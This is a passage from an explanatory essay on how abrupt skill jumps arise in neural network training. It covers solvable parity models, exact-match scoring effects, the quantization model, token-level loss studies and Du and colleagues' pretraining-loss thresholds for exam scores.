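width = ln 81 / (2ηP_k S) = 4.39 / (2ηP_k S)

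The starting strength affects the midpoint but not the width. If R(0)/S is 0.001, the midpoint comes after 6.9 units of 1/(2ηP_k S), and the width is 0.64 times the time to the midpoint. If R(0)/S is one in a million, the midpoint comes after 13.8 units and the ratio drops to 0.32. Each tenfold reduction in the starting strength delays the midpoint by 2.3 units.

The climb from 10% to 90% takes a 1.9-fold increase in training time when the starting strength is 0.001, and a 1.4-fold increase when it is one in a million. On a logarithmic time axis, both climbs would ordinarily count as jumps, but the curve is continuous. A precise enough measurement of R would show it growing by a constant percentage per step during the plateau.

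The plateau and the rise both last longer for rarer skills, in proportion to 1/P_k. If all skills start equally weak, their curves have the same shape on a logarithmic time axis and differ only in position. For α = 0.6 and a starting strength of 0.001, the most common skill is 90% learned before the next one reaches 10%. Among rarer skills, the gaps between successive rises shrink relative to the duration of each rise, and the rises of the fourth and fifth skills overlap.

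### Tests on trained networks

An ordinary network contains no parity functions at the start of training, so it needs extra time to learn which bits matter. To account for this delay, Nam and colleagues multiplied each built-in function in their model by a constant B between 0 and 1, which multiplies the growth rate of every skill by B². They fitted B to a network trained on a single skill and found B² = 1/22, so the network learned 22 times more slowly than the model with ready-made skills.

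They then kept that value and predicted the learning curves of a network trained on five skills at once, with α = 0.6. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and very small starting weights. It trained for 30,000 steps, with 4,000 new random examples at each step. Averaged over at least ten runs, each skill stayed near zero and then rose steeply at about the predicted time. The researchers had not adjusted anything to fit the four rarer skills.

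With the experiment's settings, the calibrated formula predicts a 10–90 width of about 330 steps for the most common skill and 4,300 for the rarest, or 1% and 14% of the run. The rarest skill therefore seems to arrive more gradually on a linear time axis, although the equation gives every skill the same relative speed.

Nam and colleagues also trained a small transformer with one block and four attention heads, this time with α = 0.9. They recorded when each skill reached 5% of its full strength. Over five runs, the emergence time of the kth skill grew as k^(α+1), as the equation predicts, so the fifth skill took about 21 times as long to emerge as the first.

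This power law is limited evidence for the S-shaped curve, because in the one-parameter model the time needed to reach 5% is also proportional to 1/P_k, and hence to k^(α+1). The emergence times show that skills grow at speeds proportional to their frequency and barely affect one another. The evidence for feedback between layers is the plateau in each curve, which the one-parameter model cannot produce. Enlarged plots of the transformer's curves also show a sigmoid shape.

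Similar jumps occur in cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, as well as in squared error on a numerical output. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 tasks, each asking for the parity of two bits, and measured the cross-entropy loss on new examples of each task separately. The loss on individual tasks dropped sharply at different times, while the average over all tasks fell much more smoothly. The network generally learned more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Cross-entropy is also a continuous metric, so these drops too need an explanation in terms of learning.

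### Jumps in data and network size

The S-shaped curve describes learning over training time. Nam and colleagues found that skills also appear abruptly as the training set or the network grows, but for other reasons.

With its ready-made functions, the original model can learn a skill from a single example, given enough training time. A real network needs many. To imitate this, the researchers split each parity function into D_c independent pieces whose weights the model must learn separately. If the training set contains d_k examples of skill k and d_k is less than D_c, the examples cannot determine all the weights. A fraction 1 − d_k/D_c of the original squared error remains however long training lasts. Since this error is proportional to (S − R)², the final skill strength is

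R_k/S = 1 − √(1 − d_k/D_c) if d_k < D_c, and 1 otherwise

A network trained on one skill gave D_c = 800. According to the formula, the skill reaches 10% of full strength with 152 examples, 50% with 600 and 90% with 792. This curve gets steeper to the end, whereas a sigmoid levels off. With five skills and α = 0.6, a training set needs about 1,350 examples to contain 800 of the most common skill, and about 17,700 to contain 800 of the rarest.

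The five-skill network roughly followed these predictions, but its skills appeared more abruptly than the formula predicts. In the formula, even a few examples of a rare skill help the network learn it, but Nam and colleagues suspect that a real network treats them as noise in the more common skills.

For network size, the limit is the number of hidden units. The researchers assumed that each skill needs N_c units and that the most common skills get theirs first. In a network with N hidden units that has unlimited data and training time, the strength of skill k is

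R_k/S = (N − N_c(k − 1)) / N_c, limited to values between 0 and 1

The single-skill network gave N_c = 4. A skill is therefore absent until every more common skill has four units, and then grows linearly over the next four. The fifth skill appears between 16 and 20 units, which looks very sudden on a logarithmic axis even though every skill takes four units.

The formula predicts that a network with 10 hidden units will learn two skills fully, a third to half strength, and the other two not at all. In most of ten runs, the two most common skills exceeded 94% of full strength, and the third usually ended between 52% and 92%. But one run learned the fourth skill and missed the third, and another almost entirely missed the second. Real networks therefore only tend to follow the order of learning that the formula treats as strict.

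Neither formula involves feedback between parameters. Nam and colleagues show that a one-parameter model, if extended in the same way, gives the same results for data and network size. Only the jump in training time requires the product of a and b. This limits how well the S-shaped curve can explain GPT-3's scores, which jumped with model size. In this theory, the closest match to GPT-3's jump on addition problems is a shortage of hidden units, unless larger models also move faster along the training-time curve.

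### Exact match on an S-shaped curve

A steep scoring rule can make a real jump in learning look even steeper. As an illustration that is not in the paper, suppose each token in an L-token answer is correct with probability R/S. The expected exact-match score is then (R/S)^L.

With five tokens, the score reaches 10% when R/S is 63%, and 90% when R/S is 98%. This rise takes 3.31 units of 1/(2ηP_k S), compared with 4.39 units for R/S itself to go from 10% to 90%. Exact match therefore shortens the rise by about a quarter. Adding more tokens shortens it only slightly further, and it never takes less than 3.08 units. But the midpoint comes 1.9 units later with five tokens and 5.0 units later with a hundred.

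So exact match mostly delays this jump. Its effect looks larger on a logarithmic time axis. With a starting strength of 0.001, training time must increase 1.4-fold for exact match to climb from 10% to 90%, compared with 1.9-fold for R/S. But R/S already rises steeply without exact-match scoring.

Unlike the two-parameter model, the one-parameter model has no plateau in skill, so any flat stretch in its exact-match score comes from the scoring rule. In the next table, R(0)/S is 0.001 for the two-parameter model. Time is in units of 1/(2ηP_k S) for the two-parameter model and 1/(ηP_k) for the one-parameter model.

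| Curve | Midpoint | 10–90 width | Width divided by midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parameters, R/S | 6.9 | 4.4 | 0.64 |
| Two parameters, exact match on 5 tokens | 8.8 | 3.3 | 0.38 |
| One parameter, R/S | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| One parameter, exact match on 5 tokens | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| One parameter, exact match on 100 tokens | 5.0 | 3.1 | 0.62 |

A skill that improves fastest at the start of training, when scored by exact match on 100 tokens, has almost the same relative width as an S-shaped skill with no scoring rule. The steepness of a score curve is therefore not enough to tell which process produced it, but a plot of R/S is, because it rises immediately for the first skill and starts flat for the S-shaped one.

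The choice of continuous metric also matters. During the plateau, R grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises linearly. If R/S is the probability of the correct token and starts at 0.1%, the loss on that token starts at 6.9 nats and falls by about one nat per unit of time, without a jump, before levelling off near zero. A loss that falls steadily while the score stays flat is therefore compatible with a skill that follows an S-shaped curve, at least when the correct answer starts out very improbable.

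Suppose, by contrast, that a question has two possible answers, so guessing is right 50% of the time, and that the model gives the correct answer a probability of (1 + R/S)/2. The loss then stays near 0.69 nats during the plateau before dropping, with a 10–90 width of 4.4 units. Parity is a two-answer question, so this result is consistent with the sharp drops in cross-entropy that Minniti and colleagues saw.

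Treating R/S as a probability is only an illustration, because the solvable model outputs a number, not a choice between tokens. If only the sign of that number were scored, the model would be right every time from the first step because, unlike a real network, it starts with a positive R and the correct parity function.

### Where networks depart from the equation

The built-in parity functions are the biggest simplification. Finding the right three bits out of 32 is the hard part of the task, and the equation reduces it to a single fitted constant. Nam and colleagues speculate that this works because some skills are much more common than others. A network updates the weights that are useful for a common skill much faster than those useful for a rare one, so it learns the skills roughly one at a time and repeats the same process for each. This explanation is plausible, but it would support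 the equation less if many skills were about equally common.

Real networks also finish learning more slowly than the sigmoid predicts. Several hidden units contribute to each skill, and each contribution follows its own S-shaped curve. In a small example with three hidden units, Nam and colleagues found that two contributions levelled off at about the same time, while the third took roughly twice as long. The sum starts rising when the sigmoid predicts but takes longer to level off. This delay matters for exact match, because per-token accuracy must reach 98% before a five-token answer is entirely correct 90% of the time. The width of 3.31 units is therefore probably too small for a real network.

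The equation also treats every skill as independent of the others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, call this one of the main limitations of multitask sparse parity, because many real skills build on simpler ones. They added a composite task, the parity of all 16 bits used by four smaller tasks. Within two billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task when the training data also included the four smaller ones, compared with none of 40 when the data contained only the composite task. The successful networks probably learned the four small parities first and then combined them, which is far easier than finding 16 relevant bits at once. They describe the task as fairly contrived, but it shows that accuracy on a skill can stay at zero, however often the skill occurs in the data, because the data lacks its component skills.

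Dependence between skills can also split one jump into several. Minniti and colleagues built 32 tasks that each combine two parities using NAND, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. One parity was unique to the task and the other was shared by all 32. In the task they highlight, the loss first fell to about half a bit and plateaued, an intermediate step that a single sigmoid does not have. At that point the network had learned the unique parity, which determines the answer in half of all cases and leaves 0 and 1 equally likely in the rest. The loss fell to near zero once the network had also learned the shared parity.

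Learning one task may affect another even when the tasks are independent, because they share the same network. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports how quickly total loss on multitask sparse parity fell with more training and more parameters. With the best-performing optimizer settings, the rates tended to lie between the prediction for independent skills and that of a "domino" model, in which finishing one skill triggers learning of the next.

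The equation does not cover grokking either, in which a network fits its training examples long before it succeeds on new ones. In the solvable model, the same R determines the error on both training and new examples, so one error cannot fall long before the other.

Nam and colleagues did not test the equation on language. Their tasks have a known list of skills, each with a known frequency and a label in the input that identifies it. Ordinary text provides none of these. Nam and colleagues suggest describing complex language skills as sums of simpler, independent ones, but leave that to future work.

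## Many abrupt skills inside one smooth loss curve

The compounding formula for GPT-3's arithmetic starts from a smooth power law for the loss on each token of the answer. Kaplan and colleagues measured such a law for average loss over general text, not for the digits of arithmetic answers. The formula therefore also assumes that token probabilities on a single task improve as smoothly as the average loss does.

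Sparse parity tasks show that this premise can fail. When Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 of these tasks, the drop in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median drop on a single task. It is harder to find out whether the same happens in ordinary text.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models also learn through many small jumps. They call the basic units quanta. A quantum is a piece of knowledge or skill that a network either has or lacks, such as a fact or a simple algorithm. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequencies with which text requires them follow a power law:

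p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here p_k is the share of tokens that need the kth quantum, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. After n quanta, the average loss is

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

The number of quanta learned, n, depends on the network's resources. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, and the loss in excess of a falls as N^(−α). If each quantum needs a minimum number of examples, or a training time proportional to 1/p_k, n grows as the (α+1)th root of data or time, and the exponent becomes −α/(α+1). The average loss can therefore follow a power law even though the loss on every token drops in one step.

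Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 sparse parity tasks with α = 0.4. Each task's loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped, while the mean loss fell approximately as a power law. But the exponent for training time was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because rare tasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes. Learning time grew as p_k^(−0.81), where p_k is the task's frequency, rather than the assumed 1/p_k.

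### How the jumps add up

With α = 0.6, the kth skill takes k^1.6 times as long to arrive as the first. The next table also gives the share of the remaining reducible loss (the loss above a) that each skill removes, assuming an unlimited supply of skills.

| Skill | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | 1 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 13.1 | 40 | 1,585 |
| Share of remaining loss removed | 44% | 26% | 18% | 14% | 11% | 6% | 0.6% |

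By time T, the network has learned about T^0.625 skills, so the reducible loss falls as T^(−0.6 × 0.625), or T^(−0.375). If it trains ten times as long, it learns 4.2 times as many skills, and the reducible loss falls to 42% of its previous value.

The first few skills would leave visible steps in the average, but later ones would not. Their rises also overlap. If skills follow the solvable model's S-shaped curve from a starting strength of 0.001, then when the hundredth skill reaches 90%, roughly the next 50 are already between 10% and 90%.

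One skill may affect very few tokens. Suppose the probability of the correct token rises from 10% to 74%, a gain of 2 nats, on one token in every 10,000. The average loss falls by 0.0002 nats, which is less than 0.01% of a model's loss of 2.38 nats. A test made up only of such tokens would show a large jump, while the loss curve would look unchanged.

### The same power law without jumps

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because gradual learning can produce the same average. In the derivation by Nam and colleagues, the exponent comes from the fact that every skill follows the same curve, stretched in time in proportion to 1/P_k. The shape of that curve matters much less. In the one-parameter model, which has no plateau, the loss on skill k is proportional to e^(−2ηP_k T), and with a long list of skills the weighted sum is

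Σ P_k e^(−2ηP_k T) ∝ T^(−α/(α+1))

This is the exponent of the quantization model. At any moment, the network has nearly finished learning the common skills and has barely started learning the rare ones. The boundary between the two groups moves toward rarer skills at the same rate whether the network learns each skill abruptly or gradually.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) develops a theory along these lines. It extends the quantization model, but in this theory networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel instead of completing them one by one. A smooth power law for average loss fits either theory, so any evidence for hidden jumps has to come from breaking the loss into smaller parts.

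### Loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for such jumps in Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. They recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens of held-out text for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embedding parameters, which convert tokens to and from numbers). Average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smallest models. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but on most it improved at several.

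*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* calls a token monogenic if one quantum determines its loss and polygenic if several contribute, by analogy with genes. Using these labels assumes the theory is correct. A smooth curve for one token could come from many small jumps or from none, and we can't tell which from the curve. The sharp drops are uncertain too, because the team had only one training run for each model size and some drops could be noise.

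Repeated runs make noise a less likely explanation, at least for changes during training. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, with different starting weights and data orders. They measured the loss on a million tokens of unseen text at 222 checkpoints per run. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes recurred across runs. A typical token's curve matched its own curve from another run more closely than it matched 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Because the data order differed between runs, a particular passage in the training data cannot explain the shared changes.

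Token frequency explained 76% of the variation in when the models learned each token. This agrees with the order of learning in the quantization model, although token frequency only roughly indicates how often text requires a skill.

Some of the sudden changes made predictions worse. Chang and colleagues identified 269 tokens that the models had badly forgotten at some point in training but predicted very well by the end. For 92% of them, the loss rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits (1.7 nats) and later fell back. The quantization model doesn't account for this forgetting, because it assumes that a network only adds quanta.

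Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked individual tokens through much larger runs. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They did more than 110 runs in total, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted a sigmoid to each token's loss and took its midpoint as the learning time. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer were learned later, roughly following a power law. When they aligned the curves at their midpoints, the drops had very similar shapes.

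Combining one shared shape with the measured learning times reproduced the rate at which average loss fell, whether plotted against training time, data or model size. Part of this agreement is automatic, since sigmoids that fit every token well must also add up to roughly the right average. The success of a single shape is more informative, because it means the average depends mainly on when the model learns each token, and little on differences in how it learns them.

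The fits are weaker evidence that the drops are sudden. A wide sigmoid can describe a slow decline, and a single sigmoid can merge several small drops into one. Wang and colleagues use the sigmoid as a simple way to locate each token's main drop and don't claim that learning is exactly logistic. Their learning times are still useful in practice. When they gave more weight to training samples with tokens due to be learned in a chosen period, validation loss fell 11% faster.

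### Searching for skills inside the network

Researchers have also tried to group tokens by the skill they require, since a single token is not a skill. Michaud and colleagues used gradients, which describe how the loss on a token would respond to a small change in each parameter. If two tokens have similar gradients, the network probably predicts them with the same parameters. The team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted almost perfectly and sorted them into 400 clusters. Many clusters made sense, such as one in which every token continued a numerical sequence.

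If the theory is right, cluster sizes should follow the same power law as quanta frequencies. The measured slope was −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with −1.08 expected from the loss curve. On sparse parity tasks with a known slope of −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The agreement is therefore only rough. The clusters also come from one finished model, so they cannot show whether it learned each skill abruptly.

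Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tracked skills during training. They argue that a token's loss can look smooth because the token needs several skills that arrive at different times. Their method, called POLCA, splits each training update into movements along separate directions in the space of all parameters. For a small update, the change in loss due to one direction is roughly

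slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

with a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes gives each token one curve per direction. The researchers chose directions in which the average loss curves most steeply, and kept those along which it fell over training. Then, for each direction, they clustered the tokens whose curves changed at similar times.

They first tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the tokens by ordinary loss separated the digit positions but didn't isolate carrying, the step in which a 1 moves to the next column. At most 51% of the tokens in any of these clusters involved a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best cluster. They also looked for hidden breakthroughs, changes that began after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. They found these in 35.5%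 of POLCA's clusters and in none of the clusters based on ordinary loss.

The second model had 40 million parameters and learned from English Wikipedia. Here the clusters matched grammatical patterns, such as the use of "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some POLCA curves changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens was smooth. Clusters based on ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

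Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the 35.5% figure doesn't measure how steep the changes were. The evidence that they were sudden is in the plots.

A sudden change along one direction also need not cause a jump in a test score, because the model's answer depends on all its parameters together. The ordinary loss on the English clusters stayed smooth, so the average log-probability of the correct tokens improved smoothly too. The hidden breakthroughs suggest that learning happens in abrupt steps, but in these clusters the combined effect of those steps on the model's output was smooth.

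### The order in which skills appear

If models learn distinct skills in order of usefulness, different models should learn them in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* by running 91 tasks on checkpoints from four model families, with models ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as copying a string or turning "run" into "running". The other 38 combined simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

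A task counted as learned when its exact-match accuracy first passed 80%. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Copying came first in every family, followed roughly in order by simple string operations, changes of word form, translation and multistep reasoning.

The agreement depends on how learning is defined. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as learned once a model reached 50% or 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53. They suggest that a weak model can reach such a threshold without being able to do the task. This is plausible, but it means that the shared order describes when models reach a given level of competence, not when their learning speeds up.

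In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. Exact-match scoring could produce much of this pattern by itself. To answer "RUNNING", a model must get both the word form and the capitals right, so its accuracy on the combined task will usually pass 80% later than its accuracy on either part, even if both skills improve gradually.

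A stable order is thus compatible with both explanations of jumps. Liu and colleagues measured the order in which models learned tasks, not how abruptly they learned them, and about 20 checkpoints per model were too few to resolve very short jumps. They did find that the order has some basis inside the networks. They predicted the learning curves of held-out combined tasks from similarities between the models' internal activations on different tasks, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. The errors were much larger when they used only simple tasks to make the predictions.

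Minniti and colleagues offer a reason why a network sometimes learns a combined skill before the simpler one it builds on. In their theory, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by its frequency. They tested this on pairs of parity tasks in which one task builds on the other. The network learned the simpler task first when the two were almost equally common, but usually learned the combined task first when it was five times as common. If a combined task is frequent enough, a network can therefore find a direct solution instead of assembling one from parts.

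They also looked for separate skills in a small transformer that learned from 300 examples to write numbers in English words. From its checkpoints they extracted 13 candidate units, each of which either applied to a given prediction or did not. They did not constrain the shape of each unit's growth over time. Three units gained nearly all their strength before the first checkpoint saved after the start of training, and the others did so in separate bursts between about steps 250 and 1,500. A simplified model built from such units chose the same next token as the transformer 84.7% of the time. This is better evidence of stepwise learning than a stable order is, but number naming, unlike most language, follows a few fixed rules.

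### Skills that improve gradually

Some of the same research suggests that learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete, and they grant that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation for language models. In sparse parity, losses cluster at two levels, one for tasks the network has learned and one for the rest, but Pythia's losses are not split this way. This is only weak evidence against quanta, because some words are harder to predict than others even for a perfect model.

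Chang and colleagues describe a mixture of staged and gradual learning. Their models' predictions first came to match the frequencies of single tokens, most closely around step 1,000, and then those of sequences of two, three, four and five tokens. After that, the models gradually refined their predictions of rare sequences. Chang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Evanson and others, in which most grammatical abilities improved in parallel from the start of training, with no long plateau.

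Minniti and colleagues also allow that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines. Arithmetic could be such a skill if models start with shortcuts like the rounding suspected in Llama 2.

The smooth fall in GPT-3's average loss therefore supports neither explanation of its jump in addition accuracy. The relevant measurement is the loss on the digits of the answers, at closely spaced model sizes. The edit-distance scores are closer to this than the average loss is, but they are missing for the model sizes where that accuracy rose most steeply.

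## Exam scores plotted against pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted test scores against pretraining loss. Models of different sizes followed the same curves, and on four exams the scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. They also scored two of these exams with continuous metrics and the flat stretch remained, which directly challenges the view that the choice of metric creates such jumps.

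### One curve for several model sizes

Du and colleagues trained 31 models from scratch with the same architecture, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and mixture of English and Chinese text. The three longest runs used 3 trillion tokens each for models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, and 2.5 trillion for one with 32 billion. The team saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on between 33 billion and 500 billion tokens.

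The models were tested on 12 datasets, which form six pairs of one English and one Chinese dataset. The table gives two correlations between score and loss for the checkpoints of the three long runs. The Spearman correlation is −1 if every drop in loss goes with a higher score, and the Pearson correlation is −1 if the points also lie on a straight line.

| Task | English / Chinese dataset | Scoring | Spearman | Pearson |
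|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA / NLPCC-KBQA | Exact match | −0.996 / −0.984 | −0.994 / −0.982 |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag / ClozeT | Multiple choice | −0.996 / −0.986 | −0.994 / −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE / C3 | Multiple choice | −0.977 / −0.988 | −0.963 / −0.993 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande / CLUEWSC | Multiple choice | −0.978 / −0.947 | −0.988 / −0.972 |
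| School and professional exams | MMLU / C-Eval | Multiple choice | −0.804 / −0.831 | −0.903 / −0.884 |
| Math word problems | GSM8K / GSM8K-Chinese | Exact match | −0.975 / −0.948 | −0.874 / −0.829 |

On the first eight datasets, scores improved across the whole plotted range. On MMLU, C-Eval and the two sets of math problems, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. In both groups, the points from the three models were hard to tell apart. When Du and colleagues plotted the same scores against training compute, the models followed separate curves on most tasks.

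The 28 shorter runs fell on the same curves for the first eight datasets. On the other four, they scored close to chance, so the evidence for the threshold comes from only three training runs on one corpus. The four exams also don't provide four independent confirmations, because GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, and MMLU and C-Eval are both multiple-choice exams that cover many subjects.

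Results from other model families support the shared curve but do not test the threshold. Du and colleagues used graphs published by Meta to compare LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on six tasks. Most points followed one trend, but early in training, while its loss was above 1.8, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models at the same loss. These points cover only the first 10% of its training tokens, and smoothing in Meta's graphs may have distorted them. Pythia models of different sizes also followed one curve on each of six tasks. But even the largest Pythia model scored no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released the LLaMA checkpoints needed to test the threshold.

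Models from the three long runs were also tested on three BIG-Bench tasks on which Wei and colleagues had reported emergent abilities. Scores on these tasks, too, turned upward partway through the plotted range of loss.

### Emergence redefined by loss

Du and colleagues proposed replacing model size with loss in the definition of emergence. Under their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If a score of 0 stands for chance performance, then

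score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold and f(L) rises as the loss falls.

The older definition follows from this one. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the part that a larger model cannot remove. The ability therefore appears once

N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The required size depends strongly on the gap between η and L∞. If α is 0.5, a gap of 0.3 requires four times as many parameters as a gap of 0.6. Anything else that lowers the loss, such as more training text, lets a smaller model reach the threshold. This would help explain why the same ability has appeared at very different sizes across model families. For example, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more tokens and better-filtered text.

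However, the definition allows f to rise gradually below the threshold. It did so on all four exams, and the graphs show something closer to a bend than a jump.

Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on where the graph starts. A model with random parameters would perform at chance on all 12 datasets. The first checkpoint in each long run came after about 43 billion tokens, and by then the models may already have passed the thresholds for the eight easier datasets. If so, TriviaQA has a threshold just as MMLU does, but the models passed it before the first plotted checkpoint.

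### The flat stretch under continuous metrics

Multiple-choice accuracy could stay at chance while the probability of the correct option slowly rises. To test for this, Du and colleagues rescored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the average probability that the model gave to the correct option.

The average probability of the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss fell to the threshold, and then rose. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was already improving while the loss was above the threshold, and it improved faster once the loss fell below it. The earlier improvement appears at first to support the metric explanation.

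Du and colleagues treat a Brier score of 0.75 as the chance level and don't count improvements until the score falls below it, because a model can reach 0.75 without knowing any of the answers. The correct answers on these exams are spread evenly over the four options. A model that always gives the first option a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it always gives that option 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, its score is 1.02. If it gives every option 0.25, its score is 0.75, the best possible for a model that ignores the question. In all three cases, the correct option gets an average probability of 0.25.

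The argument is a sound warning, but a Brier score worse than 0.75 doesn't prove that a model's answers are no better than chance. Suppose a model gives its top option a probability of 0.9, splits the rest evenly among the others, and is right 35% of the time. It beats chance by ten percentage points, yet its overconfidence gives it a Brier score of 1.14. The average probability of the correct option is stronger evidence. It would be 0.34 for this model, but it stayed near 0.25 in the three long runs.

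For MMLU and C-Eval, this rules out the simplest version of the metric explanation, in which the correct option steadily gains probability but not enough to become the model's top choice. MMLU is also fairly sensitive to small improvements over guessing, because it has 14,042 questions. A guessing model's score would typically vary by only about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points on C-Eval's 1,346 questions. The test format could still have some effect, since a model may have knowledge that it would show in another format but not when answering by letter.

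GSM8K differs because Du and colleagues published no continuous metric for either set of math problems. Models write out their reasoning on these problems, so exact match could hide small gains in the reliability of each step for a long time. If scores were pure noise above the loss threshold, the Spearman correlation should be weaker, as it is for MMLU at −0.804. For GSM8K it is −0.975 on the same checkpoints, so its scores may have been rising slowly before the visible bend. This evidence is weak, since noise below the threshold also affects the correlation, but it leaves the metric explanation open for the math problems.

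The same argument about baselines weakens an earlier piece of evidence for the metric explanation. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. Du and colleagues infer from the unusually low values in the published graph that the scores had been divided by the number of options. On that scale, uniform guessing would score 0.25 on a question with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing. If Du and colleagues are right about the scale, the smooth improvement of the smaller models might reflect only less confident guessing.

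### What a loss threshold explains

A loss threshold marks where an ability appears, but crossing an average loss of 2.2 cannot itself cause the ability, because training adjusts the parameters in response to errors on particular tokens. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) similarly argues, from a philosopher's perspective, that debates about loss thresholds overlook the changes inside the network that produce an ability.

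One possible reason for a shared threshold is that models learn skills in order of frequency. For example, suppose an exam depends on skill 50, and skill frequencies follow the quantization model with α = 0.6. Once a model has learned the first 50 skills, nearly all its remaining reducible loss comes from rarer skills, which account for 6.9% of the reducible loss at the start of training, regardless of model size.

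Now suppose that larger models learn every skill faster by the same factor. In the next table, one unit of time is how long the slowest model takes to learn the first skill.

| Learning speed | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time when skill 50 arrives | 523 | 131 | 33 |
| Reducible loss remaining | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The three jumps occur at widely separated training times but at the same loss. The loss only measures how far each model has got through the list and does not cause the jumps.

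If the exam instead draws evenly on skills 50 to 500, the score starts to rise when 6.9% of the reducible loss remains and keeps rising until 1.8% remains. The curve bends and then climbs gradually, much like the curves for MMLU. The illustration also fits Du and colleagues' suggestion that the two groups of datasets differ in difficulty. RACE questions have a similar format to MMLU questions, but their answers are in the accompanying article, whereas MMLU requires broad knowledge that rarely comes up in ordinary text.

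The match would be only approximate in real models. A small model with a long training run might master the common skills but lack the capacity to learn rare ones, while a large model with a short run might have partly learned many of both. The two could have the same loss but somewhat different abilities. The illustration also doesn't explain why exams and math problems share a threshold of about 2.2. For that, they would have to depend on a common skill, or on different skills that happen to be about equally frequent.

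A shared threshold is also not evidence that the skills arrive abruptly. In both the two-parameter and the one-parameter models of Nam and colleagues, skill strength depends only on learning speed multiplied by time. Within either model, all skills would therefore follow a single curve when plotted against loss, but the width of that curve would differ between the models. With α = 0.6 and a starting strength of 0.001, an S-shaped skill climbs from 10% to 90% while the reducible loss falls by 22%. For a skill that grows fastest at the start, the loss must fall by 69% for the same climb. Measuring this width could help decide between the two models, but only on a test of one narrow skill, because MMLU mixes too many subjects.

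### A threshold in a small recall task

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found loss thresholds in a task that does not use all-or-nothing scoring. Their transformers read mixed segments of several number series. In each series, a fixed mathematical rule turns one set of five numbers into the next. Every segment starts with a label that identifies its series, and the labels change from one example to the next. When a label appears again, the model has to recall the right series and continue it.

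The researchers measured the squared error of each prediction, which shrinks as the prediction gets closer to the correct value. The error on the first prediction after a repeated label stayed high at the start of training and then dropped sharply. The drop began after about 15 million training examples when the model had one series to recall, and after about 25 million when it had five. Later predictions in the same segment started to improve much earlier.

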